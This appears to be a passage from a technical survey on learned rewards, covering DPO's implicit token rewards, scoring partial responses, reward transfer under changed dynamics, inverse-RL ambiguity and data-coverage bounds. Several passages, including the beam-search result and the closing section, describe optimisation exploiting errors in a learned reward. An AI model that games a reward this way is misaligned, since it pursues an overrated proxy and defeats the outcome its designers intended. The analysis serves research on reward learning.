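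Language models are the largest application of learned rewards, and their responses vary widely in length. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats writing a response as a decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the model produces an end token. Because the state contains the whole text so far, a potential on states is also a potential on histories. The paper defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping with γ = 1.

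People normally compare finished responses to the same prompt, so their answers leave the score of unfinished text open. The depot task can serve as a very small example. Suppose a response begins with the token A or the token B, and the rest follows automatically. The finished responses have scores of 10 and 8. Here are three ways to divide these scores, with the running total after the first token:

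| Division of the score | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last token | 0 | 0 |
| Everything on the first token | 10 | 8 |
| As in r′ | 1 | 20 |

If a length limit cuts the response off after one token, the first division favours neither A nor B, the second favours A and the third favours B.

Standard training uses the first division, apart from a penalty at each token for departing from a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and uses a different division. Rafailov and colleagues show that it implicitly gives each token the reward

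β·log(π / π_ref),

where π and π_ref are the probabilities of the token under the trained model and the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that β = 1 and the reference model chooses A or B with equal probability. The optimal trained model chooses A 88 per cent of the time, so the implicit rewards for the first token are log(0.88/0.5), about 0.57, for A and log(0.12/0.5), about −1.43, for B. All later tokens have a reward of 0 because they leave no choice. The difference is 2, as it should be.

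DPO's implicit reward equals the true token reward plus potential shaping, where the potential is the value of the best continuation after allowing for the penalty. In the example, the value before the first token is about 9.43, so A's implicit reward is 10 − 9.43 = 0.57. Rafailov et al. prove that this form can represent every group of equivalent token rewards, so DPO can learn the optimal policy for any of them. But the guarantee requires the compared responses to start from the same prompt and run to the end. The proof does not show that a token's implicit reward is the value a person would give that token.

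The evidence on single tokens is encouraging but slight. The paper takes a summary of a post about a job offer and introduces two errors, a salary of 250,000 instead of 38,000 and a management position instead of an entry-level one. The implicit rewards distinguished the incorrect words and stayed similar for the rest. The paper describes this as a qualitative observation that needs larger studies.

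A language model chooses when to stop, but this exit is less dangerous than the one at B, because producing the end token is a step with its own reward and people can compare the finished response with others. If the response that stops after B is worth 0, a reward that gives 20 for B must give −20 for the end token after it. The comparisons ensure this if they include such short responses.

A text that reaches the length limit stops without an end token, so the trainer has to choose how to score it. If every such text gets a 0, the effect depends on a constant for each prompt that the comparisons leave open. For example, scores of 10 and 8 for two finished texts fit the comparisons as well as −2 and −4 do, but the model learns to finish before the limit when finished texts score above 0 and to write until the limit stops it when they score below 0.

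Scores for unfinished text also matter when a program searches for a good response by extending several partial texts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. The cut is temporary, so the score should include the value of what may follow. DPO's implicit reward has this form, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that searching with it is equivalent to searching for the most probable text under the trained model. They tested this search on 256 summarization prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Keeping five partial texts at a time raised the share of wins against the human-preferred summaries by 10 to 15 per cent over keeping one. With more than five, the responses became much longer and won less often, which the researchers see as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

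A score that predicts how well a text will turn out can be wrong if the text ends at the point where it is scored. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far, and estimates it from sampled continuations. A promising first half of a proof gets a high score, although it is of little use to someone who needs the whole proof.

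Using such probabilities as step rewards would also bring back the survival bias. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.9 after every step would earn 9, while an equally promising three-step solution would earn 2.7. If each step instead earns the change in probability, the total reward is the final result (1 or 0) minus the starting probability, whatever the solution's length.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tests how well a reward model's intermediate scores predict its final score. In one example, the model scores answers to a question asking for the capital of Italy. The score for "It is Rome" falls during the first two words and rises sharply when "Rome" appears. If the answer continues with "also known as The Eternal City", the score falls again, then partly recovers once the model has read the whole phrase. Cutting either answer off in the middle would leave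 it with a low score that has little to do with the quality of the finished answer.

Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary reward models, which learn from complete responses, can reliably score partial ones. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) warns that their scores for partial text can lead to worse responses. But *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored the first 100 tokens of responses by a Llama model and found a correlation of 0.81 with the scores of the full responses. This correlation probably overstates how well partial scores predict full ones, because some responses had fewer than 100 tokens and so received the same score twice. It also seems to be calculated across all prompts together. If so, it partly reflects differences in scores between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

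*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports that training a reward model on only the first 50 or 40 per cent of each response's tokens made little difference to its accuracy on a standard test of reward models, and sometimes improved it. Keeping 33 or 25 per cent reduced accuracy slightly. Much of what distinguishes a preferred response from a rejected one therefore seems to appear early. This makes a reward that gives too much credit to the opening harder to detect, because it can rank finished responses almost as well as one that divides the credit correctly.

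*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) trains a reward model on pairs of partial responses as well as complete ones. It assumes that if people prefer one finished response to another, the beginning of the first is also better than the beginning of the second. It drops pairs that a reference reward model scores in the opposite order, and gives less weight to pairs with a small difference in score, which are usually the shortest texts. In the depot example, the assumption would count against r′, because the finished response that starts with A is better, so A alone should score higher than B alone. But a response that opens with a mistake and later corrects it can be better overall even though its first half is worse. The reference model was trained mainly on complete responses, so its scores for partial text are also uncertain. Checking whether it dropped the right pairs would require people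 to judge the unfinished texts.

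## Do new environment dynamics change the optimal policy?

Engineers may learn a reward in one environment and use it in another with different dynamics. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a reward learned in simulation and used in the real world, where the same action can have slightly different effects. New dynamics can change which policy is optimal under the true reward. A learned reward is still good enough if its optimal policies change in the same way.

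### Equal returns with new probabilities

Let P₂(τ | π) be the probability that policy π produces the trajectory τ under the new dynamics. Suppose that γ and the episode length stay the same, and that G′(τ) = G(τ) + c for every complete trajectory the new dynamics can produce. Then

V₂′(π) = Σ P₂(τ | π) · (G(τ) + c) = V₂(π) + c.

This is the proof from the original task with new weights in the sum. It works for any weights that add up to 1 and are the same for both rewards, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order under the new dynamics. The dynamics can also be non-Markovian. For example, a floor could become more slippery each time the agent crosses it.

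In the depot task, suppose that r and r′ depend only on the places the agent visits, so it earns the first reward for arriving at A or B, whichever of them it was trying to reach. Originally every move succeeds. In the new environment, an agent that tries to go to A gets there with probability 0.4 and otherwise ends up at B. An agent that tries to go to B ends up at A with probability 0.9. With γ = 1, the expected rewards are:

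| Agent tries | Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r | 0.4 | 0 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| A | r′ | 12.4 | 0 | −3.6 | 8.8 |
| B | r | 0.9 | 0 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| B | r′ | 2.9 | 0 | 6.9 | 9.8 |

The new dynamics change the optimal policy in the same way for both rewards. The agent should now try to go to B, because that is the more reliable way to reach A. Under r′, trying to go to A still has the higher expected first-step reward (12.4 versus 2.9), because that attempt often ends at B and earns the advance of 20. But an agent that reaches B more often also incurs the deduction more often, so the advance and the deduction cancel whatever the probabilities are.

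The same is true in the middle of an episode. The earlier formula for the highest expected return still to come,

Q′(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Φ(h),

holds for every set of transition probabilities, because all later values of the history potential Φ cancel along each trajectory separately, before any averaging. The best action after h is therefore the same under both rewards.

New dynamics can violate the conditions of this result indirectly. For example, if a slippery floor slows the agent and a time limit stops it in the corridor, the agent keeps the advance on the route via B. If the rewards depended on both the attempted action and the place, "tried A, arrived at B" would be a new trajectory that comparisons in the original task could not have covered.

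The shared constant c can also cause problems when the dynamics change. In the earlier example with two buildings, people compared routes only within each building, and a reward that fitted all their answers gave the best routes returns of 1 (east) and 5 (west) instead of the true 8 and 5. This error is harmless while a fair coin decides which building the agent enters. It matters if a new entrance lets the agent choose between a left door, which leads east with probability 0.7, and a right door, which leads east with probability 0.3. The left door is worth 7.1 under the true reward and the right door 5.9, but under the fitted reward they are worth 2.2 and 3.8, so the agent chooses the worse door.

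Small errors in the fitted returns can also grow when the dynamics change. If no return is off by more than ε, the agent loses at most 2ε under any dynamics, by the same argument as in the original task. But a small average error can become large if the new dynamics make badly fitted trajectories more common. Suppose a policy produces a certain trajectory one time in a thousand, and its return is off by 10 while all others are correct. The average error is 0.01. If the new dynamics make that trajectory occur half the time, the average error becomes 5. In general, the average error can grow by at most the largest factor by which any trajectory's probability increases, which is 500 here.

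### Rewards that agree only on average

Suppose the agent can bet on a coin flip. One reward function gives 4 for a bet whichever side comes up, and another gives 8 for heads and 0 for tails. As long as the coin is fair, each policy has the same expected return under both rewards. But a single trajectory can have different returns under the two, so they meet only the weaker of the two definitions of return-equivalence that Arjona-Medina and colleagues use.

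If heads instead comes up with probability 0.2, the bet is still worth 4 under the first reward but only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 under the second. If the agent can take a sure payment of 3 instead, it should bet under the first reward and refuse under the second. Every trajectory in this example was already possible with the fair coin, and only the probabilities have changed.

As in the porter example, comparisons of single trajectories can distinguish the two rewards. Under the second reward, people would prefer the bet to the sure 3 more than 99 per cent of the time after heads and about 5 per cent of the time after tails.

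But a reward model cannot use this information if its input does not include the coin's result. Many reward models take only the current state and action, so they must assign the bet a single value before the coin lands. If the second reward is the true one, people choose the bet over the sure payment in about 52 per cent of comparisons with the fair coin. With the sure payment held at 3, the model therefore values the bet at about 3.08. This value reflects the fair coin's probabilities and stays at 3.08 when the coin changes, so the agent keeps betting and earns 1.6 on average instead of 3. Including the next state in the model's input, or the whole history through the coin's result, would avoid the problem.

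Arjona-Medina's RUDDER method shows how the same mistake can enter later, during training. For a bet that pays 8 or 0 on a fair coin, its ideal redistribution gives the agent 4 for betting, then 4 for heads or −4 for tails. Each trajectory's return still equals the bet's payout, so this reward remains safe when the probability of heads changes. If that probability falls to 0.2, the average return from betting is 4 + 0.8 − 3.2 = 1.6, the same as under the original reward.

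However, some of the proposed learning algorithms estimate an action's value from its immediate reward alone, because in the ideal form all later rewards average 0. That average depends on the old coin. With the new coin, they average −2.4, but an algorithm that ignores them still values the bet at 4. Another variant estimates the expected later rewards and corrects for them, so it could handle the new coin if it re-estimated them.

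### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Equality in expectation is a much larger problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an agent's behaviour instead of from comparisons. An agent decides whether to bet based on the average payment, so with a fair coin it makes the same choice whether the bet pays 4 on both sides or 8 on one and 0 on the other. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell which bet the agent faced.

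Skalse and colleagues call a change to a Markov reward an S′-redistribution if it preserves the expected reward of every action in every state. Such a change moves reward between the possible next states, written S′. They prove that the Q-function, which gives the expected return of each action in each state, determines the reward only up to such changes (Theorem 3.1). Anything calculated from a Q-function leaves at least this much ambiguity about the reward. This includes the behaviour of an agent that always acts optimally and of one that only chooses better actions more often.

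Their Theorem 4.2 concerns what this freedom does under new dynamics. Choose any number for each state and action. Then some S′-redistribution of the true reward has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards under the new dynamics, wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The coin is enough to show the proof. Let the bet pay x for heads and y for tails, and let L be the value we want it to have under the new dynamics:

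0.5x + 0.5y = 4

0.2x + 0.8y = L

These two equations have a solution for every L. For L = 100, it is x = −156 and y = 164. An agent that learned this reward from behaviour with the fair coin would value the bet at 100 with the new coin, although its true value is 1.6 or 4. The same argument works with more than two outcomes, because two different lists of probabilities that each add up to 1 cannot be multiples of each other, so the two equations never conflict.

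A small change in the dynamics can have this effect if the payments are larger. If the probability of heads falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, payments of −4,796 for heads and 4,804 for tails still average 4 before the change and 100 after it.

Skalse and Abate derive two results about policies from this, for any data source that gives the same data for all S′-redistributions of a reward. By Theorem 52, whenever the new dynamics differ from the old ones, some pair of rewards produces the same data but has different optimal policies under the new dynamics. By Theorem 53, the two rewards can be as far apart as possible on the distance used earlier for discount factors, which is 1 when two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. The old and new dynamics need to differ in only one state.

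They illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around. In the old environment the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work in the same way. In the new environment every move succeeds. Two rewards that agree in the old environment can lead to opposite policies in the new one. For example, suppose the first reward gives 1 for any move with a rightward part, −1 for any move with a leftward part, and 0 for straight up or down. The second gives −1 for straight right and 2 for both rightward diagonals, with the signs reversed for leftward moves, and 0 for straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under the first and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second. Once every move succeeds, the agent does best by going right under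 the first reward and left under the second.

These results depend on rewards that can differ between next states. If the reward can depend only on the state and action, the only S′-redistribution leaves the reward unchanged, and Skalse and colleagues note that the Q-function then determines the reward uniquely. They add that restricting the reward in this way is an assumption about the true reward, which may or may not be justified. The second reward in the betting example violates this assumption.

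The restriction also leaves some dependence on the dynamics when the data are behaviour rather than a Q-function. Skalse and Abate point out that a potential can enter such a reward through its average over the next states. Suppose an action leads to A half the time, and we add 10 to the reward for the action and subtract 20 when the agent leaves A. The average change is 10 − 10 = 0, so behaviour stays the same. If the action later leads to A nine times in ten, the average change is 10 − 18 = −8, and the learned reward undervalues the action by 8. Comparisons between trajectories would have revealed the difference, because trajectories through A lose 10 and the others gain 10.

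Another restriction is to let the reward depend on the state alone. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) remarks that such rewards usually transfer better, but its method instead looks for a reward built from a small number of features. The researchers recovered rewards from the exact optimal policy in one gridworld and tested them in two others (Blocked and Sticky). Their method came close to optimal behaviour in both and did better than two methods that learn state-only rewards. This suggests that a correct assumption about the reward's structure can matter more than the number of its inputs, though results from two small gridworlds are weak evidence about larger tasks.

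Demonstrations under several dynamics reduce the ambiguity. If we know that the bet is worth 4 with a fair coin and 1.6 when heads has probability 0.2, we can work out that it pays 8 on heads and 0 on tails, which gives its value for every other coin. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a method that chooses the dynamics for an expert's next demonstration based on how much information the demonstration would provide. The resulting reward transfers to all the dynamics available for demonstrations, but it can still be wrong for other dynamics if they depend on parts of the reward that no demonstration revealed. For instance, a bet on a three-sided die has three unknown payments, so knowing its value under two sets of probabilities is not enough to determine them all.

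### Why noisy comparisons avoid this result

Theorems 52 and 53 apply only to data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories don't meet this condition, because replacing payments of 4 and 4 with 8 and 0 changes the return of every trajectory that includes the bet, and therefore the probability that people prefer it to the sure payment. By the earlier result on noisy comparisons, unlimited answers determine every possible trajectory's return up to a shared constant, so the positive result above applies.

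Skalse and colleagues describe Q-values and returns as complementary data. Q-values determine the potential but leave S′-redistribution undetermined, whereas returns rule out S′-redistribution but leave some potential shaping undetermined. The potential shaping that returns allow is harmless when the dynamics change, because it moves reward between the steps of one trajectory, and those steps all occur together or not at all. S′-redistribution moves reward between trajectories, whose relative frequency depends on the dynamics.

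Their paper concludes that a very wide range of data sources, namely everything one can calculate from a Q-function, is too ambiguous for transfer to new environments. Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories fall outside that range, but part of the ambiguity still applies to them. Changing the reward for a next state that was impossible under the old dynamics is also an S′-redistribution, and no comparison of trajectories that were possible under those dynamics can detect it.

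### When comparisons give only the order

The protection depends on knowing how large the differences between returns are. Suppose the depot task has a third route that leads to a dead end, and the true returns are 10 via A, 8 via B and 0 for the dead end. A judge who never makes mistakes reveals only the order of these returns, which is the same for returns of 10, 1 and 0. As long as every move succeeds, the agent is sure to complete whichever route it picks, so it picks A under both sets of returns.

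Now suppose that half of all attempts to reach A end in the dead end. Trying A is then worth 5 under both sets of returns. Going via B is worth 8 under the true returns but only 1 under the fitted returns, so an agent trained on the fitted returns tries A and gets 3 less on average than it would via B. More generally, if the attempt succeeds with probability p, it is worth 10p. Trying A is better under the true returns only if p is above 0.8, but under the fitted returns it is better whenever p is above 0.1, so the optimal policies differ for any p between 0.1 and 0.8.

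The loss can approach the whole range of returns. If the route via B were really worth 9.9 but the fitted reward gave it 0.05, the agent would still try A when the chance of success was only 1 per cent, and would earn 0.1 on average instead of 9.9.

Even without a change of dynamics, data that give only the order can lead to the wrong policy if the original task already includes a gamble of this kind. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues leave noiseless comparisons out of their list of data sources that suffice for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment. A deterministic simulation can hide the problem because the fitted reward always produces the right behaviour there.

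A finite data set can leave a similar gap even if judges follow the logistic formula, because they rarely make mistakes when returns are far apart. Suppose the three routes have returns of 30, 15 and 0, and people compare each pair 10,000 times. The data will almost certainly contain no mistakes, and the same would be likely if the middle return were 11 or 19. The data therefore hardly distinguish these values, but the optimal policy can depend on them. A gamble between 30 and 0 beats the middle route if its chance of success is above 37 per cent when the middle return is 11, or above 63 per cent when it is 19.

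Gambles like these also show that, in general, no condition much weaker than equal returns would guarantee the same optimal policies under new dynamics. By Proposition 86 of Skalse and Abate, which resembles the earlier theorem on preferences between gambles, two Markov rewards rank all probability distributions over trajectories from the same state the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

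Requiring two rewards to agree under all Markov dynamics is slightly weaker than requiring them to agree on every distribution over trajectories, because no single environment lets policies produce all of those distributions. In Skalse and Abate's example, an action in state 1 leads either back to state 1 or to state 2. One reward gives 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving, the other gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving, and both give 0 for everything else. Whatever the transition probabilities, this action has a positive average reward under both, and every other action has zero. Policies that take it more often and earlier are therefore better under both rewards, even though the two rewards give individual trajectories different returns. The agreement can fail if the action's effects depend on how the agent reached state 1, because a path after which the agent stays may then be better under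 one reward and a path after which it moves better under the other.

### When the memory depends on the dynamics

So far, the reward has been a fixed function of the history. That is no longer true if the reward uses an estimate of something relevant that the agent can't observe.

Suppose the agent in the chest task cannot tell whether it has picked up the key. In the old environment, the pick-up succeeds nine times in ten, so after a visit to the key room the agent's belief that it has the key is 0.9, and the expected reward for trying the chest is 0.9 × 10 = 9. In the new environment, the pick-up succeeds only three times in ten, so the expected reward is 3. If the reward model still uses a belief of 0.9, the agent will prefer the chest to a sure prize of 5 at the same distance.

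The agent's observations and actions before it tries the chest are the same in both environments. But the value of this trajectory was an average over two hidden cases, with and without the key, and the new dynamics change how often each occurs. This is again equality in expectation, this time within a single observed history. If the model could also observe whether the lid opened, it could give 10 or 0 afterwards and would not need a belief about the key.

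*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* analyses how far such a belief can drift from the correct one. After each step, the learner updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using an estimated model of the dynamics and of the observations. An error in the model enters again at every step. The paper proves (Theorem 4.1) that the average error in the belief after t steps is at most

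c · (1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α), with α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_O),

provided that α is below 1. Here c is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. The number κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap for two different current states, in the worst case. It is 1 if the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 if some two states never lead to the same place. κ_O is the corresponding overlap for observations. With κ_P = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.5, α is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 2c, however long the episode is.

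The theorem concerns errors in estimating one fixed environment, but the same calculation applies if a designer keeps the old model after the dynamics have changed. The parameter error then includes the difference between the old and new dynamics. If α is well below 1, a small change in the dynamics causes only a small error in the belief.

The condition on α excludes the kind of memory that history-dependent rewards typically need. An agent with the key keeps it, and an agent that leaves the key room without it stays without it. These two hidden states rarely lead to the same next state, so κ_P is close to 0 and α is about 1 or more. The bound then gives no useful guarantee. The error may still be small in practice, and the paper acknowledges that its condition can be too cautious for nearly deterministic environments. But a mistaken belief about the key persists unless a later observation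 corrects it.

More comparisons do not necessarily make the learned reward more accurate. The paper's upper bound on the error in that reward (Theorem 6.9) has three parts. One shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, and the other two depend on the error in the belief and on the strength of a correction that keeps the estimate stable. With the paper's choice of that strength, these two together grow roughly with the square root of the belief error, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. The actual error may be lower than the bound.

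The paper's way of building the reward does have an advantage when the dynamics change. It learns a reward for each hidden state, 10 with the key and 0 without, and calculates the belief separately. A designer who knows the new dynamics can replace the model that produces the beliefs and keep the reward. A recurrent network that learned to give a reward of 9 after a visit to the key room has no separate belief model to replace, so it would need new comparisons or some other correction.

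The analysis also compares the correct and incorrect beliefs after the same history of actions and observations. But an agent that acts on the incorrect belief may behave differently from the start. In the chest task, it might walk straight to the chest when it should have gone back for a second attempt at the key, and so never make the observation that would have corrected its belief. The paper leaves this feedback between beliefs and behaviour to future work.

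## What happens on trajectories the comparisons never covered?

A change in dynamics is harmless if the two rewards agree on every complete trajectory the agent can now produce. Comparisons can guarantee this agreement only for trajectories that people have judged, unless an assumption about the reward extends it to others.

Suppose the true reward gives 10 for reaching a door with the key, 0 for reaching it without the key, and −1 for every step. In the training environment, the only path to the door leads past the key and takes six steps, for a return of 10 − 6 = 4. An agent that wastes two steps on the way gets 2. Because no agent in this environment reaches the door without the key, a memoryless reward that gives 10 for reaching the door with or without it, and −1 for every step, produces the same returns and predicts people's answers equally well.

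Then someone opens a shortcut that takes two steps and misses the key:

| Route | True return | Return under the memoryless reward |
|---|---|---|
| Past the key, six steps | 4 | 4 |
| Shortcut, two steps | −2 | 8 |

An agent that trains on the memoryless reward takes the shortcut and gets −2 when it could have gotten 4. In terms of the history potential, the memoryless reward's lead is 0 at the end of every training trajectory but 10 at the end of the shortcut.

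A reward model with memory can make the same mistake. A recurrent network may well record whether the agent has the key, but in the training data the agent always has it when it reaches the door. The comparisons therefore don't constrain the network's reward for arriving without the key, which could be 0, 10 or −1,000.

### Three kinds of gap

The comparisons might lack the shortcut because a wall blocked it during training, so no policy could have taken it. The shortcut might also have been open, but the policy that collected the data never took it, or took it occasionally but not in any of the sampled runs.

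More data of the same kind helps only in the last case. If the policy takes the shortcut once in 10,000 runs on average, 5,000 comparisons (10,000 runs) have about a 37 per cent chance of missing it, but 50,000 will almost certainly include it. If the policy never takes the shortcut, researchers have to collect data with a different policy. If a wall blocks the shortcut, they have to change the environment or show people a simulated run.

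The theorems of Skalse and colleagues assume unlimited data about all possible trajectories, so the data lack only the trajectories that the environment makes impossible, and these matter only if the environment changes. Real data sets also lack possible trajectories that the data-collecting policy never takes or the sample happens to miss. These gaps can mislead an agent even in the original task, because the agent can follow the missing trajectories.

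If the reward may depend on the whole history, a reward function can agree perfectly with the data and still give an unseen trajectory any return. The reward for that trajectory's last step applies only to that exact history, so it can take any value without changing a predicted answer. This includes histories longer than the training clips.

An assumption about the form of the reward can determine the return of a trajectory the comparisons never covered. Suppose an agent chooses left or right at each of two steps, and people's answers fit returns of 3 for left-left, 4 for right-left and 6 for right-right. If the reward for each step depends only on that step's choice, going right instead of left in the second step adds 6 − 4 = 2, so left-right must have a return of 3 + 2 = 5. If the reward may depend on history, left-right can have any return. But the assumption that history doesn't matter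 can be wrong, and in the door task it produces the false value of 8 for the shortcut.

### Familiar steps in unfamiliar sequences

A data set can contain every state and action many times and still lack most trajectories. With two possible next states at each of 20 steps, there are 40 combinations of step and next state, but 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories. If people compare 10,000 pairs of randomly generated trajectories, each of the 40 combinations appears about 10,000 times, but the comparisons include at most 20,000 different trajectories, under 2 per cent of the total.

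Most of the missing sequences may not matter. If the reward depends only on the current step and on whether the agent has the key, a few examples with the key and a few without it can stand in for thousands of sequences. But the learner has to know or guess that the key is the only part of the history that matters, and the data must include the relevant situations.

Repeated visits to a situation don't show what other actions would lead to if the agent always does the same thing there. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, give the example of a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after each late delivery on it. The records contain many shipments and many late deliveries on the route, but no shipment just after a late delivery, so they cannot show whether lateness persists into the next period. One shipment sent then would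 test this.

They prove the point with a small maze in which the agent can wait or run. One model stores the first signal, left or right, and shows it again when the agent runs, while a second model has no memory and shows a random signal. Both models show random signals while the agent waits. If the agent always waits, the first model enters each of its two memory states half the time, but the data are equally probable under both models. Someone who thought the two models equally likely at the start will therefore still think so after any amount of data.

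In general, two such models remain indistinguishable exactly when the data-collecting policy has no chance of reaching a pair of memory states, one from each model, and then taking an action for which the models predict different observations. Earlier guarantees for learning such models from fixed data assume that the policy's data can distinguish them. Murjani and Patel found that this assumption failed in three of their four test environments.

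Their learner observes the reward at every step, whereas comparisons give information only about the total. The negative result therefore carries over to comparisons. If two history-dependent rewards agree on every step in the data, no comparison between the recorded trajectories can distinguish them.

### How much the data must cover

Theorists measure coverage by a ratio. For a target policy π, such as the optimal one, and a data-collecting policy μ, the trajectory coefficient is the largest value of

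P(τ | π) / P(τ | μ)

over all trajectories τ, where P is again the probability that a policy produces τ. The step coefficient is the largest ratio of this kind for a single state and action at a given step. A low coefficient means good coverage. If μ never does something that π does, the coefficient is infinite, and *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes improvement as impossible in that case without further assumptions.

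Suppose μ chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 20 steps, while the optimal policy is deterministic. The step coefficient is 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the trajectory coefficient is 2²⁰, or more than a million.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed learning from a fixed set of comparisons when the reward is any function of the whole trajectory, which includes every history-dependent reward. They assume that answers follow a known formula such as the logistic one, that returns lie in a bounded range, and that the true reward is among the candidates the learner considers. This last condition is called realizability. With high probability, the learned policy then falls short of the target policy by at most a constant times

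C · κ · √(log M / N),

where N is the number of comparisons and M is roughly the number of distinguishable candidates. The factor κ is large when people's answers barely change with the difference in returns. For logistic answers and returns between 0 and 10, it is about 22,000, because judges almost never err across a gap of 10.

C measures how much larger a candidate's error can be on the target policy than on the data. If every function of the trajectory is a candidate, C can be as large as the square root of the trajectory coefficient. In the coin-tossing example, C² could be about a million, and the guarantee would require a million times as many comparisons as with C = 1. A narrower class of candidates can make C much smaller. Zhan and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid the dependence on the trajectory coefficient in general, and that a low step coefficient is not always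 enough even when the true reward depends only on the current state and action. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore assumes a realizable reward and trajectory coverage of the optimal policy.

A later result is more favourable to Markov rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that the average squared error in returns under a new policy is at most about H³ times the step coefficient times the error on the data, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps and a step coefficient of 2, that factor is 16,000, against a million for the trajectory coefficient. For 100 steps, it is 2 million, against about 10³⁰. (These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

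Their proof uses the fact that under a Markov policy, the future is independent of the past given the present state. If the learned reward's accumulated error on reaching a state varied a lot from run to run, later errors would not depend on it and so could not cancel it, and the errors in the returns would vary as well. Small errors in the returns therefore mean that the accumulated error is nearly the same whenever the agent reaches a frequently visited state, so the learned reward differs from the true one by approximately a potential that depends only on the state. Such a potential also cancels on unseen combinations of familiar steps.

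This is compatible with the negative result for Markov rewards because the two groups assume different data. Jia and colleagues require trajectories from a single policy that chooses each action from the current state alone, while Zhan's group allows any distribution over trajectories. In the left-right task, suppose that half the recorded agents always go left and the other half always go right. Each choice appears in half the data at each step, so the step coefficient is 2 for a policy that goes left and then right, even though no recorded agent does that. Adding K to the reward for going left at the first step and subtracting K from the reward for going left at the second changes neither recorded return, but it raises the return of going left and then right by K. Data pooled from several agents, or from one agent whose policy changes during training, can therefore have such a gap even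 if every policy ignores the past.

The favourable result gives no such advantage for unrestricted history-dependent rewards. These rewards become Markovian if the state contains the whole history, but then the last state and action make up the complete trajectory, so the step coefficient is as large as the trajectory coefficient. Jia's group makes this point about language models, where each state contains all the text so far.

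A short memory can avoid this growth. If the learner knows that the reward depends on the state, the action and whether the agent has the key, the data must cover the combinations of these at each step. If it must choose between several possible memories, the error in a candidate reward depends on both the true memory and the candidate's, so the data must cover the combinations of the two. Murjani and Patel's criterion uses the same combinations.

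But even one bit of memory can be hard to cover. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) first confirm that step coverage of the optimal policy is enough to learn from comparisons when the return is a sum of rewards for states and actions, the candidates include the true reward, and the learner's value estimates are flexible enough. They then consider tasks that give a reward of 1 only if every step succeeds, like a combination lock with a choice of 0 or 1 at each of 20 positions. One bit recording whether there has been a mistake so far would make the reward Markovian.

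An agent that chooses at random tries both digits at every position equally often, so the step coefficient is only 2. But it opens the lock once in about a million attempts, and all the failures look alike. Ren and Xie prove that after n trajectories with known outcomes, the average shortfall in the worst case is at least

¼ · (1 − n / 2ᴴ⁻¹).

For 20 steps and 20,000 trajectories, this is 0.24, compared with a best possible return of 1. Getting it below 0.125 takes more than 262,000 trajectories. Comparisons are no easier to learn from than the outcomes themselves, because they reveal no more information. Learning takes this much data even though the memory is tiny, because the data almost never contain a late step without an earlier mistake.

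### How optimisation finds the errors

A rare error can become common when the dynamics change or when an agent optimises the reward. Suppose the shortcut to the door was open during training and the data-collecting policy took it once in 10,000 runs. The memoryless reward's average error is then only 0.001, but an agent trained on this reward takes the shortcut every time and scores 6 less than the best policy.

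Let V and V̂ be the expected returns under the true and the fitted reward, and let π* and π̂ be the policies that maximise them. The argument behind the earlier bound of 2ε then gives

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)].

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the fitted reward underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the policy the agent chose. In the door task these amounts are 0 and 10, and the actual loss is 6. Neither amount is an average over the data, so a low error on the data does not by itself limit the loss.

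Jia and colleagues use this inequality to turn a bound on the errors into a bound on the loss. The result requires Markov rewards, a realizable candidate class, and data that cover both the best policy and the policy the agent chose. The bound on the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it contains the factor exp(2V_max), where V_max is the range of returns. They consider this exponential growth inherent in the logistic formula. For a range of 10, the factor is about 485 million, so the theorem shows how the loss shrinks with more data, but the bound is too large to be useful for a data set of ordinary size.

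An agent that maximises the fitted return is likely to choose a trajectory whose return the model overestimates. Suppose that the best trajectory in the data has a return of 10, which the model has fitted correctly, and that the million or so unseen trajectories of the 20-step task all have a true return of 6. Suppose also that the model's errors on the unseen trajectories are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of a million such errors is usually close to 5, so some unseen trajectory has a fitted return of almost 11. The agent picks that trajectory and gets 6 instead of 10. Testing the model on randomly chosen unseen trajectories would not reveal the problem, because its average error on them is about 0.

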